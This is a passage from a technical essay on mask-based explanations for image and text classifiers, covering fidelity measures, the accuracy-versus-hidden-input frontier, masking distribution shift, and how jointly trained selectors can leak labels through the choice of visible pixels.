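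The preprint's text does not give the accuracies of the unmasked classifiers, so it is harder to tell how much the masks reduce accuracy. A fidelity of 92.46% on CIFAR-100 could mean that accuracy fell from 60% to 55.5%, or from 40% to 37%. Fidelity also depends on how accurate the comparison classifier is. A masked model that gets 60% right has a fidelity of 80% against a classifier that gets 75% right, but only 67% against one that gets 90% right.

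Fidelity can also make a loss of accuracy look small when the unmasked classifier makes very few errors. If the MNIST classifier was right on 99% of digits, which is ordinary for a convolutional network, a fidelity of 98.83% means that the masked one was right on 97.8%, so the error rate more than doubled, from 1% to 2.2%.

Fidelity is below 100% in every row of the table, so every run listed lost some fidelity. The losses are larger for the colour photographs than for the digits and clothes, even though the best runs on the photographs left three to four times as many pixels visible. Fidelity was 3.5 percentage points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, though the images are the same size and more pixels were visible. But the table has only one run per dataset, and measuring how steeply fidelity falls as more pixels are hidden would require several runs on each dataset, each hiding a different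 share.

Reporting the best run is legitimate for the claim at issue because the frontier depends only on the best attainable accuracy. If one pair keeps 96% of its accuracy with 96% of the pixels hidden, the frontier is at least that high, however many other pairs fail. This assumes that the pair was not just lucky on the test images, but with CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, luck should account for about a percentage point at most. The other runs are more informative about what someone training a single pair should expect.

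### The rest of the runs

Tagaris and Stafylopatis write that about one in three CIFAR-10 models came near the optimum. More detailed breakdowns by pretraining and by estimator each show 7 optimal runs out of 40, or 17.5%. The figures would agree if "one in three" excluded collapsed runs and about 19 of the 40 had collapsed, leaving 7 of 21, or if "near the optimum" was a looser standard than "optimal".

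Among the runs that did not collapse, the mean hidden share was 0.80 with deterministic thresholding and 0.65 with stochastic thresholding. On an image of 1,024 pixels, these means would leave about 205 and 358 pixels visible, respectively, compared with 39 in the best CIFAR-10 run.

The preprint also reports a mean FII of 0.82 for the stochastic runs, which is incompatible with a mean hidden share of 0.65. If fidelity is at most 1, no run's FII can exceed its hidden share, so the mean FII cannot exceed the mean hidden share. Fidelity could be above 1 if masking improved a classifier, but a mean FII of 0.82 would require the masked models to be about a quarter more accurate than the unmasked ones.

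The deterministic averages are also suspicious, though not impossible. A mean FII of 0.79 with a mean hidden share of 0.80 requires a typical fidelity of nearly 99%, but the best CIFAR-10 run had just under 96%. Runs that hide less may well keep more accuracy, but all of them would have had to keep almost all of it to produce these averages.

(These conflicts come from checking the published averages against each other, and the preprint doesn't discuss them. One of the figures may be a misprint, or the averages may cover different sets of runs.)

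The conflict affects the choice between stochastic and deterministic thresholding. Stochastic thresholding looks better by mean FII (0.82 against 0.79), but deterministic thresholding looks better by mean hidden share (0.80 against 0.65). Until someone resolves the conflict, the averages aren't a reason to prefer either method. The table of best runs doesn't depend on these averages.

### What decided whether a run succeeded

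In the 2020 experiments, runs reached the optimum more often when the straight-through estimator included the sigmoid's slope than when it didn't. Bengio and colleagues found the reverse in 2013, but on different tasks. Seven successes divided among several settings are also too few to rank the settings with confidence.

The counts for slope annealing are also inconsistent. Tagaris and Stafylopatis write that no run with a slope rate of 0.1 was optimal, but they list that rate for their best CIFAR-10 run.

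Later work confirms that the choice of estimator can make a large difference by itself. *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026) reports on networks designed for hardware in which each unit switches on or off at random. Test accuracy levelled off below about 93% with the simplest straight-through estimator in the hidden layer, but exceeded 98% with another estimator in that layer. This five-point gap is larger than the loss of fidelity in the best CIFAR-10 run.

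Pretraining, which means training a network on its own before joint training begins, also affected the outcome. One reason it can matter is a problem called interlocking, in which each network adapts to the other's bad habits. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* illustrates it with a text of two sentences, of which the selector may show one. Sentence 1 is more informative. The loss depends on which sentence the selector shows and which one the predictor has learned to use:

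| | Predictor has learned sentence 1 | Predictor has learned sentence 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1. But suppose the selector starts with sentence 2 and the predictor learns to use it, for a loss of 2. If the selector alone switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has never learned to use that sentence. If the predictor alone switches, the loss rises to 20. Neither can lower the loss by changing alone, so the pair stays with the worse sentence.

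The study also proves that this follows from the objective. If the predictor always adapts fully to the selector, the loss is a concave function of the selector's probabilities. With two sentences, the loss can therefore peak at an intermediate probability of showing sentence 1 and fall towards 0 and 1. Gradient descent then moves the probability to 0 or 1, depending on which side of the peak it starts.

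A collapse has the same structure, with a blank image in place of the worse sentence. It also helps explain why a pair's starting point could decide where it finished. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the risk that a predictor adapts too quickly to an untrained selector's noisy selections. One precaution is to train the predictor on random subsets of features before joint training, as *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information* does. According to *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024), earlier remedies made interlocking less likely but did not eliminate it.

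A failed run is therefore poor evidence about the task. The successful and failed runs used the same images, so the pixels needed for the higher score were always available. At a success rate of 17.5%, a researcher who trained ten CIFAR-10 pairs would have about a 15% chance of getting no optimal run. With no optimal run, the researcher would probably report a steep trade-off between hiding pixels and keeping accuracy, even though much of the loss came from the training.

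Tagaris and Stafylopatis conclude the opposite from their successful runs, writing that "a high degree of interpretability can be imputed into Neural Networks". The best runs support this claim for small images, but only if their accuracy came from the pixels left visible. The preprint includes no test for leakage.

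## Real losses of accuracy and losses caused by the method

The best 2020 run on CIFAR-10 lost about 4% of the unmasked classifier's accuracy. This loss reflects a real trade-off only if the hidden pixels held information about the class that no predictor could recover from the 39 visible ones. Those 39 pixels may have been enough, in which case a better-trained pair would have lost nothing.

The frontier is the best accuracy attainable for each share of the input that is hidden. Where the frontier falls as more of the input is hidden, the trade-off is real, and better training cannot remove it. The method causes any gap between a model's accuracy and the frontier.

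Suppose the best attainable accuracy is 90% on whole images and 86% with 95% of the pixels hidden, and a trained pair reaches 70%. Of the 20 points lost, only 4 are a real loss from masking, and the method causes the other 16.

Experiments can only bound the frontier from below, because training one pair doesn't rule out a better one. Showing that the frontier falls requires knowing how the labels depend on the features, which nobody knows for photographs.

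### Why the frontier never rises

When masks are fixed in advance, independently of the input, a predictor given 50 pixels can ignore ten of them and do whatever a predictor given the other 40 would do. The best predictor with 50 pixels is therefore at least as accurate as the best one with 40 of those pixels. Any 40-pixel mask can be extended to 50 pixels, so the frontier either stays flat or falls as masks get smaller.

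Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, prove the same result for two common losses. For squared error, with the label written as a number y, the proof rests on an identity:

average variance of y given fewer features = average variance of y given more features + average variance of the fuller prediction given fewer features

The left side is the lowest squared error attainable with the smaller set of features, and the next term is the lowest attainable with the larger set. The last term measures how much the prediction from the larger set varies among inputs that have the same values on the smaller set. This variance can't be negative, so hiding features can't lower the lowest attainable error. For the classification loss, Hong and colleagues show that the lowest attainable loss rises whenever a hidden feature carries information about the label that the visible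 features don't.

The result doesn't cover masks chosen by looking at the input, because the choice of mask can then carry information about the label. It also describes the best possible predictor, which a network trained on limited data may not resemble.

### Two toy tasks

In the first task, an image has ten pixels and one of two equally common labels, and every pixel is a copy of the label. One visible pixel is enough for perfect accuracy, so the frontier stays at 100% up to a hidden share of 90%, then drops to 50% when the mask hides the last pixel.

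In the second task, each of 101 pixels agrees with the label 60% of the time, and the pixels err independently of each other. The best predictor takes a majority vote of the pixels it can see:

| Visible pixels | Hidden share | Best accuracy | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 60% | 61% |
| 9 | 91% | 73% | 75% |
| 25 | 75% | 85% | 86% |
| 101 | 0% | 98% | 100% |

When about 90% of the input is hidden, accuracy stays the same in one task and falls by a quarter in the other. No training method could change either result.

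However, the share of pixels a mask can hide depends on how many there are. If the second task had 1,024 pixels of the same quality, a mask could hide 90% of them, and the remaining 101 or so would still give an accuracy of 98%. With enough pixels, a mask can hide most of the input with little loss of accuracy, even if each pixel provides only weak evidence.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of what masking removes. In the second task, two visible pixels give the same accuracy as one, 60%, because the second pixel can only agree with the first or produce a tie. The classification loss still falls, from 0.673 to 0.654, because the predictor can be more confident when the two agree. A flat stretch in a plot of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the hidden features were uninformative.

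### Losses from the objective and the optimiser

In the same task, a badly chosen penalty can exaggerate the trade-off. The first visible pixel lowers the classification loss by about 0.020, and each further pixel lowers it by less. With a penalty λ of 0.021 per visible pixel, showing any pixel adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so the objective is lowest when the mask hides everything and the predictor guesses. An experimenter who tried only this value would see accuracy fall from 98% to 50%. That result is on the frontier, at its far end, but the experimenter would not learn that 85% accuracy is possible with 25 pixels.

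Failed optimisation, as in the collapsed runs of 2020, puts a pair below the frontier, and the selector's design can do the same. Phang and colleagues fed their selectors the internal activations of a classifier and varied which of its five blocks the selector received. A selector trained against a changing pool of classifiers and given only the earliest block produced masks with an average value of 0.8%, which show almost nothing, and its error rate in locating the main object was 71.9%. With only the last block, and the same images and objective, the average rose to 48.5% and the error rate fell to 35.2%. Phang and colleagues also report a large benefit from tuning the size penalty separately for the two halves of their objective, which score the visible and hidden parts of the image.

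### Classifiers that have never seen a blank

Masking can also reduce accuracy because the classifier was never trained on images with blank regions. Jain, Salman and colleagues measured this distribution shift on ImageNet in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). When they blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. With a quarter of the image blacked out, the network's changed predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to its original ones.

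The masked images still contained useful evidence. Jain and colleagues repeated the test with a vision transformer, which processes an image as separate patches, so one can drop a patch instead of painting over it. The transformer kept most of its original answers even with large parts of the image missing, and its wrong answers were usually related to the right ones. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches removed also made its answers much more stable.

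In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) present layer masking, a remedy that needs no retraining. It carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each layer that combines neighbouring values, it erases the hidden region and fills a thin strip along the border with averages of the adjacent visible values, so the layer's input has no sharp artificial edge. Each layer also passes on an updated mask that marks every output computed from at least one visible value.

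They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet while removing more and more 16-by-16 patches. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the fraction removed, which is roughly the average accuracy over the whole range:

| Order of removal | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most important patches first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
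| Least important patches first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

Within each row, the network and visible patches are the same, so the differences come entirely from what replaced the hidden patches. With layer masking, accuracy stayed above 70% when up to half of the patches were removed at random.

In the black and grey columns, removing patches at random also did more damage than removing the most important ones first. If the damage came from missing evidence, the reverse should be true. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares look like a crossword, whereas the important patches tend to form one connected region. With layer masking, removing the most important patches first does more damage, as expected.

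A ResNet-50 whose training had included grey blanks exceeded 0.577, scoring 0.723 with plain grey fill and random removal, but only 0.605 with layer masking. The best way to mask therefore depends on the kind of masking used in the network's training.

Missing words cause the same trouble for text classifiers. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) tested eight classifiers, one built on the language network BERT and one on RoBERTa for each of four datasets. They replaced a text's words with an "unknown" marker, most important word first, until the classifier changed its answer. Their score, also called fidelity, is 1 minus the average share of words replaced by that point, so it differs from F.

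The BERT and RoBERTa classifiers detected toxic Wikipedia comments about equally well, with scores of 90.3 and 90.7 on F1, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses. But BERT's fidelity in this other sense was 30.4%, and RoBERTa's was 11.8%. RoBERTa never changed its answer on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so RoBERTa arguably behaved better.

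Removing more words sometimes raised a classifier's confidence. For the review fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words", one classifier's confidence in "positive" fell from 99.1% to 71.7% as "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" were removed. It rose to 94.8% when "The" and "and" were also removed, leaving only "words". Crothers and colleagues found that masked texts produce internal representations unlike those of ordinary texts. For film reviews, which averaged about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), masking two tokens was enough to put a review far outside the training data.

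These results are a reason for caution about trade-offs measured on classifiers that were not trained on masked images. The 2020 pairs are less exposed to this problem because their predictors were trained on masked images from the start.

### Retraining and the random-mask baseline

An earlier way to remove the distribution shift was to retrain the classifier on masked images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used this idea in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), for methods that rank pixels by importance. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch, and measures its accuracy. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are replaced, the better the ranking.

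Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the uninformative features look important. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

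Their most important result for the trade-off comes from a control in which they chose the pixels at random. The figures are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and the retrained one is an average over five networks:

| Condition | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Whole images | 76.68% |
| 90% of pixels removed at random, no retraining | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels removed at random, with retraining | 63.53% |

Without retraining, hiding 90% of the pixels lowers accuracy by 76 points. Retraining recovers 63 of them, so at least four-fifths of the apparent loss came from the distribution shift. The other 13 points may be a real loss, or further training might recover some of them.

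A random mask doesn't depend on the picture, so it can't carry information about the label. The 63.53% must therefore come from the visible pixels, which makes it unusually clean evidence that much of the information in a photograph is redundant.

It also means that any claim about hiding most of the input needs a random mask for comparison. Here the random mask has a fidelity of 83% (63.53/76.68) with 90% of the input hidden. A trained selector with the same two scores would look impressive on its own, even though it did no better than choosing at random. When Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three popular ways of ranking pixels (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation), none of them beat the random ranking.

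For the best CIFAR-10 run of 2020, the matching baseline would be a predictor trained on about 39 random pixels per image. The selector would deserve credit only for the difference between the run's accuracy and the baseline's. The baseline must be trained because a comparison with an untrained one, like the 0.5% above, would make any selector look better than it is.

There is already some evidence of redundancy on CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test there in which accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone, for three of the ranking methods. The 30% of pixels that these methods considered least important were enough for the original accuracy. (This evidence is weaker than Hooker's, because the rankings depend on the image and ROAR can't exclude leakage through the pattern of removal.)

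In the same test, rankings that produced smooth heat maps did slightly better than those that produced detailed ones, and smoothing a detailed map closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) likewise finds that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a mask removes scattered pixels, their neighbours still hold nearly the same information, but removing a whole patch removes the neighbours too. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on the mask's pattern as well as its size.

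Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that the network ROAR retrains is not the one whose decisions needed explaining. This objection matters a great deal for explaining a particular classifier, but not for the frontier, which describes the task.

### When masking raises accuracy

Masking sometimes improves a classifier, which seems to contradict a frontier that never rises. The explanation lies in the limited number of training examples.

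Suppose there are ten training images, each with one informative pixel and a thousand meaningless ones that are black or white at random. The chance that a given meaningless pixel matches the labels of all ten images is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one of the thousand will match. Nothing in the training data distinguishes that pixel from the informative one, and a classifier that relies on the meaningless pixel will fail on new images. Hiding the meaningless pixels prevents this. With ten thousand training images, such a coincidence would almost never happen, so masking would not be needed to prevent it.

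Hong and colleagues tried to exploit this with a method called ALIGN. They train a classifier alone for 200 steps, then alternate between it and a second network, the masker. The masker learns a small, smooth mask for each image such that the classifier is confident on the masked image and not on the rest. The classifier continues to learn from whole images, but it now incurs a penalty when its Grad-CAM heat map differs from the mask. Its accuracy, compared with ordinary training of the same network, was as follows:

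| Image set | Ordinary training | ALIGN | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOC2007 | 85.35% | 86.91% | +1.56 |
| LabelMe | 80.80% | 80.23% | −0.57 |
| Caltech101 | 99.73% | 99.98% | +0.25 |
| SUN09 | 80.87% | 82.54% | +1.67 |
| Terra Incognita, location 38 | 77.89% | 83.62% | +5.73 |
| Terra Incognita, location 43 | 76.35% | 72.47% | −3.88 |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 72.69% | 77.27% | +4.58 |
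| Terra Incognita, location 100 | 88.47% | 90.54% | +2.07 |

ALIGN gained on six sets and lost on two. Hong and colleagues attribute such losses to masks that leave out a few relevant features.

These gains don't contradict the frontier, because the ALIGN classifier receives the whole image at test time and the mask only affects what it learns. ALIGN was more accurate on the full input than ordinary training, so ordinary training was below the frontier at a hidden share of zero.

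In a separate test, Hong and colleagues did suppress part of the image, by blurring everything outside the mask. An ordinarily trained classifier scored 85.92% on VOC2007 with the learned masks, about the same as on whole images, but 80.00% with masks from SAM, a general-purpose tool for outlining objects. Poor masks caused this loss of about six points. The result can't be compared with those from hiding 95% of the pixels, because blurring leaves some information in place and the test did not fix how much of each image was blurred.

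The frontier also holds only for the population of images on which it was measured. Snow helps identify polar bears in Arctic photographs but not in zoo photographs, so a model that ignores snow loses accuracy on the first and may gain some on the second. When Hong and colleagues trained on LabelMe and tested on Caltech101, ALIGN raised accuracy from 90.04% to 96.63%. When they trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, it lowered accuracy from 73.37% to 65.77%. Across the 24 such pairs they report, ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training on 14 and less accurate on 10.

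Fidelity can therefore hide a real loss as well as exaggerate one. If a mask lowers accuracy by three points by removing information but raises it by three points by reducing overfitting, fidelity is 1 and there seems to be no trade-off. Comparing the masked accuracy with that of a stronger unmasked classifier, trained on more data, would reveal the loss.

### The curve as a compression problem

Information theory has a standard way to describe this kind of curve. When a computer compresses a photograph, a smaller file means a less exact copy, and rate-distortion theory studies the smallest file for each level of error. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, apply the idea to explanations. The rate is the size of the mask, and the distortion is the change in the classifier's output when random values replace the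 hidden features. For a classifier Φ, an input x, a mask m and random values r,

rate = sum of the entries of m

distortion = average of (Φ(x) − Φ(m × x + (1 − m) × r))²

The goal is then to find the smallest mask that keeps distortion within a given limit, or the mask of a given size with the least distortion. The original method combines size and distortion in a weighted sum, with a weight like the penalty λ. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) instead fixes the maximum size, which avoids the risk of choosing a bad weight.

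This curve resembles the frontier, but it describes only one input and one fixed classifier, and it can differ greatly from the frontier. In the earlier example, ten pixels each copy the label, written as +1 or −1. If a classifier averages all ten and outputs the sign of the result, showing one pixel and replacing the other nine with random signs gives a distortion of 0.90, on a scale where showing everything gives 0 and showing nothing gives 1.10. The classifier is right only about 62% of the time, because the nine random values often outweigh the true one. A predictor trained on the single visible pixel would always be right, so the frontier is flat here even though this classifier's curve is steep.

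More realistic replacement values can reduce the discrepancy, and *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions extensions of the framework that adapt these values to the data. In this example, all ten pixels always agree, so realistic values would copy the visible pixel and the distortion would be zero.

Macdonald and colleagues also show that finding the best mask, or even a nearly best one, is hard in the worst case. In practice, every method uses a heuristic search. If the search misses a better mask, the measured curve can look worse than the true one, which is another loss caused by the method.

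A fixed classifier can also make the curve look too good. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues) scores a mask by dividing the share of the class probability it retains by the share of the image's information it retains. Pixel masks with no smoothness requirement did best on one version of this score, but they did so by creating edges that weren't in the photograph. In one case, the mask's edges formed the shape of a barn, and the classifier classified the image as a barn.

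### Which tasks have a steep frontier

Premise 4 of the 2020 argument extends a result from four small image datasets to classifiers in general. Whether the premise holds depends on how the evidence for a task is distributed across the input.

The frontier is flat when the input repeats the same evidence, as in the task with ten copies. Photographs are partly like this because neighbouring pixels are similar, and the random-removal result on ImageNet suggests that the redundancy is not limited to tiny images. At the usual ResNet-50 input size of 224 by 224 pixels, though, removing 90% still leaves about 5,000 pixels, while the best CIFAR-10 run left only 39.

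Resolution alone can change the hidden share. Enlarging a 32-by-32 image to 64 by 64 quadruples the number of pixels but adds no information. Showing 39 pixels then gives a hidden share of 99% instead of 96%. High hidden shares should therefore be easier to reach with large photographs, but the hidden share is a poor measure of how much of the evidence a mask has removed.

Short inputs have the opposite problem, because "over 95% hidden" isn't a meaningful target for them, whatever the method. The film reviews that Crothers and colleagues used averaged about 12 tokens, so hiding 95% of one would leave less than a single token. The Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens, which would leave about five. The artificial datasets of Jethani and colleagues have eleven features, of which up to five matter. When five matter, a mask can hide only the other six, or 55%, without losing any that matter.

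The frontier falls steadily when the answer depends on many weak, independent clues, as in the 60% task. A medical risk score that adds up small contributions from dozens of measurements would show the same pattern if the measurements were largely unrelated.

Masking reduces accuracy most steeply when a task's features matter only in combination. Suppose ten pixels are each lit or unlit at random, and the label records whether the number of lit pixels is odd. A predictor that sees all ten can be right every time, but if any one is hidden it can only guess, because the answer depends on the missing pixel.

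Finer distinctions between classes probably also make the frontier steeper. A patch of colour may be enough to tell a truck from a cat, but telling a maple from an oak may require the outline of a leaf. This may be why fidelity was lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 in the best 2020 runs, although the CIFAR-100 pair may just have been harder to train.

The four 2020 datasets are favourable in most of these respects. Each image shows one main object, neighbouring pixels give much of the same information, and three of the four datasets have only ten classes. Premise 4 is plausible for similar images. It is false for classifiers in general, because the 60% task and the odd-or-even task both have frontiers that fall, and no training method can flatten them while the mask is fixed in advance.

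## How a mask can carry the answer

Premise 3 of the 2020 argument is that the accuracy of the jointly trained pairs came from the pixels left visible. Leakage would make this false, because the selector's choice of pixels could then supply the answer.

Suppose the 28 rows of an MNIST image are numbered from 0 to 9, starting again at 0 after each 9. The selector first classifies the digit. If it is a 7, the selector shows one lit pixel from a row numbered 7 and hides the other 783 pixels. The predictor receives a black image with one bright dot and predicts 7 from the number of the dot's row. This works for nearly all images, because a digit at least ten rows tall has lit pixels in rows of every number.

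Such a pair is as accurate as its selector and hides 99.9% of the pixels. But the visible pixel is little evidence for a 7, because a 1 or a 4 could easily be lit in the same place. The selector classifies the image from pixels that it then hides, and signals the answer through the position of the one it leaves visible, so the mask explains nothing about how the image was classified.

### One pixel is enough

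Training can produce a code like this without anyone designing it. Jethani and colleagues tested L2X, a jointly trained method from 2018 in which the experimenter fixes the number of visible features in advance. On MNIST, they tried six settings between 1 and 200 pixels and kept the smallest one whose accuracy was within 5% of a network trained on whole images. That setting was a single pixel, with which L2X classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for the whole-image network.

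That is a fidelity of 98.2% with 99.9% of the pixels hidden, which gives an FII (fidelity multiplied by the share of pixels hidden) of 0.98. The best MNIST run of 2020 scored 0.973. The two experiments used different comparison classifiers, and L2X would have scored 0.97 against a classifier that was right 99% of the time. Either way, a mask that explains almost nothing can match the best 2020 result.

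A single pixel's value can reveal only a little about which digit an image shows. If every pixel were either black or white, a predictor that always saw the same pixel could give at most two answers, and would be right on about 20% of digits. Choosing a different pixel for each image could raise accuracy somewhat, since a few positions are lit almost only in certain digits. But EVAL-X, an evaluator that Jethani and colleagues built to ignore answers encoded in the choice of pixels, was barely better than guessing on the pixels that L2X chose.

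A small example shows how two networks can arrive at a code. Suppose half the images are 1s and half are 7s, and a certain pixel is lit in 60% of the 7s and 40% of the 1s. At first the selector shows this pixel whenever it is lit, so the predictor learns that a visible dot means a 60% chance of a 7. The selector can distinguish 1s from 7s, so it can lower the loss by hiding the dot in 1s, where it makes the predictor favor the wrong answer. Once the selector has hidden half of those dots, a visible dot means a 75% chance of a 7. The predictor adapts by giving 7 a higher probability, so the remaining dots in 1s increase the loss more, and the selector hides those too. In the end a visible dot always means a 7, even though the pixel is still lit in 40% of the 1s.

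### Why the objective rewards a code

The experimenters allowed L2X only one pixel. When the objective penalizes visible features instead, a pair can show more, but Jethani and colleagues prove that a pair showing at most one feature still achieves the lowest total loss.

Their Lemma 1 assumes that the input determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty grows with the number of visible features. They prove it by counting how much information a mask can hold, but there is also a direct argument:

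1. Assign a different feature to each class. There are enough features to do this.
2. Take any pair that shows two or more features on some inputs. Change the selector so that, wherever it used to show anything, it now shows only the feature assigned to the input's class. Where it used to show nothing, leave it alone.
3. Change the predictor so that, when it receives one visible feature, it gives the class assigned to that feature a probability of 1. When it receives no visible features, its answer stays the same.
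4. On inputs where the old selector showed nothing, the loss is unchanged. On all other inputs the classification loss is now 0, the lowest possible value. The penalty is no higher than before, and it is lower wherever the old selector showed two or more features.

The new pair therefore has a lower total loss, so the old pair was not the best. This argument does not depend on the values of the visible features. With a penalty of 0.01 per pixel, a pair that classified every digit perfectly from 39 well-chosen pixels would have a total loss of 0.39, compared with 0.01 for the code.

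The proof also requires the predictor to distinguish visible features from hidden ones, so Jethani and colleagues assume a placeholder that no real feature equals. L2X sets hidden pixels to zero, as the 2020 pairs did, so on MNIST a hidden pixel looks the same as a visible black one. The lemma then doesn't strictly apply, and a code has to rely on lit pixels, as the row code does. Judging by L2X's 96.0%, this is not much of an obstacle.

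A further lemma also covers inputs whose class is uncertain, where the selector can use different masks for different degrees of confidence. A 784-pixel image has 307,721 possible masks with at most two visible pixels, so the selector can signal that many different sets of class probabilities by showing no more than two pixels.

All of this concerns the best possible pair, which training may not find. Jethani and colleagues also tested two penalized joint methods on MNIST. The baseline BASE-X learned to signal 1s and 7s by showing a few pixels or none. INVASE showed much the same pixels for every digit, which the researchers attributed to poor optimization.

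### How much a mask can hold

One might hope that a mask with only a dozen visible pixels is too small to carry an answer. To check, measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. There are about 10²⁶ ways to choose 12 pixels out of 784, so the choice alone can carry

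log₂ (number of ways to choose 12 of 784) ≈ 86 bits

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Mask | Capacity of the choice | Needed to name the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 784 pixels (L2X on MNIST) | 9.6 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 12 of 784 (best 2020 run on MNIST) | 86 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 39 of 1,024 (best 2020 run on CIFAR-10) | 235 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 46 of 1,024 (best 2020 run on CIFAR-100) | 267 bits | 6.6 bits |

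Restricting the selector to lit pixels on MNIST does little to stop the mask from carrying the answer. An average digit has about 149 lit pixels, and the choice of which 12 to select can still carry 57 bits.

These figures count the masks that a selector could choose from, so they are not evidence that any selector used a code. A selector that picked out the most informative strokes of each digit would have the same capacity. But hiding more pixels does not prevent leakage, since even a mask that shows a single pixel can carry three times the information needed to identify the digit.

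### Switch features

In the examples so far, the mask carries the whole answer. A mask can also carry part of it, while the visible features supply the rest. The explanation is then more plausible but leaves out something important.

Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on the temperature. Below 20°C, profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate. At 20°C or above, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature is a switch feature because it matters every day, but only in whether it is below 20°C.

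When a masker and a predictor are trained together, the masker can hide the temperature on warm days by replacing it with zero. The predictor learns that a zero in the temperature slot means a warm day, so it predicts profit as well as before. Anyone reading the masks would wrongly conclude that temperature matters only when it is cold.

Their Theorem A.1 shows that the usual objective rewards this. It compares two objectives that look alike. Under the intended one, the predictor may use only the values of the visible features. Under the one that researchers actually minimize, the predictor receives a full row of features with a placeholder in each hidden slot, so it can also learn from which slots are hidden. The theorem assumes that the penalty λ is small enough for the best pair under the intended objective to show every important feature. For the café, the proof runs as follows:

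1. Start from the best pair under the intended objective, which shows the temperature every day. It has the same loss under both objectives.
2. Change the selector so that it hides the temperature on warm days.
3. Change the predictor so that it treats a placeholder in the temperature slot as "20°C or above".
4. On cold days nothing has changed. On warm days the predictions are the same as before, because the exact temperature makes no difference once it is known to be warm, but the penalty is lower by λ.

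If 60% of days are warm, the average loss falls by 0.6 × λ. The pair that researchers want therefore does not minimize their objective, and better training will not fix that.

The proof works equally well if the selector hides the temperature on cold days, but hiding it on whichever kind of day is more common saves more. By Corollary A.2, which follows from this, some pair has a lower loss than the intended one and wrongly omits the switch feature at a rate equal to the probability of its most common range, which is 60% for the café. Ellinson and colleagues remark that training may not find such a pair, and that other pairs may omit the feature even more often.

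In the café example, the day must be cold if hot chocolate sales are visible and warm if iced tea sales are visible. The predictor can infer the temperature range from which drink's sales are visible, so the selector can hide the temperature every day. Jethani and colleagues had already proved this as their Lemma 2, for cases where each branch uses a different set of features. In their example, a patient has chest pain, and the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, decides whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about the risk of death. When the selector and predictor are trained jointly, the selector can show the scan or the X-ray but never the troponin. Theorem A.1 is more general because it also applies when both branches use the same features in different ways.

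To see how often this happens, Ellinson and colleagues used three artificial datasets with eleven random features. The sign of the eleventh, the switch feature, decides which of the others affect the label. It is positive half the time, so Corollary A.2 gives an achievable omission rate of 50%. Over 20 runs per dataset, INVASE identified the switch feature as important about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, when both should have done so every time. INVASE missed almost no other important features. It found between 83% and 90% of all important features, and correcting only the switch feature would have raised that to at least 99.8% on all three datasets.

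The closeness of 51% to the bound is weaker evidence than it looks. Each branch in these datasets uses a different set of features, so by Lemma 2 a pair that never shows the switch feature has the lowest loss. INVASE hid it about half the time. Hiding the feature for only one sign may be easier to learn, because zero lies at the edge of the values that stay visible and the predictor needs only a threshold. On datasets built in the same way, Jethani and colleagues found lower rates of identification, 38% to 47% for INVASE and 24% to 62% for L2X. When Ellinson and colleagues made the features correlated, INVASE's rates in single runs ranged from 6% to 84%. L2X is a weaker test of the theorem because it has no penalty per feature, and the five visible features that Ellinson and colleagues allowed it were enough to show every relevant one.

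### A definition of encoding

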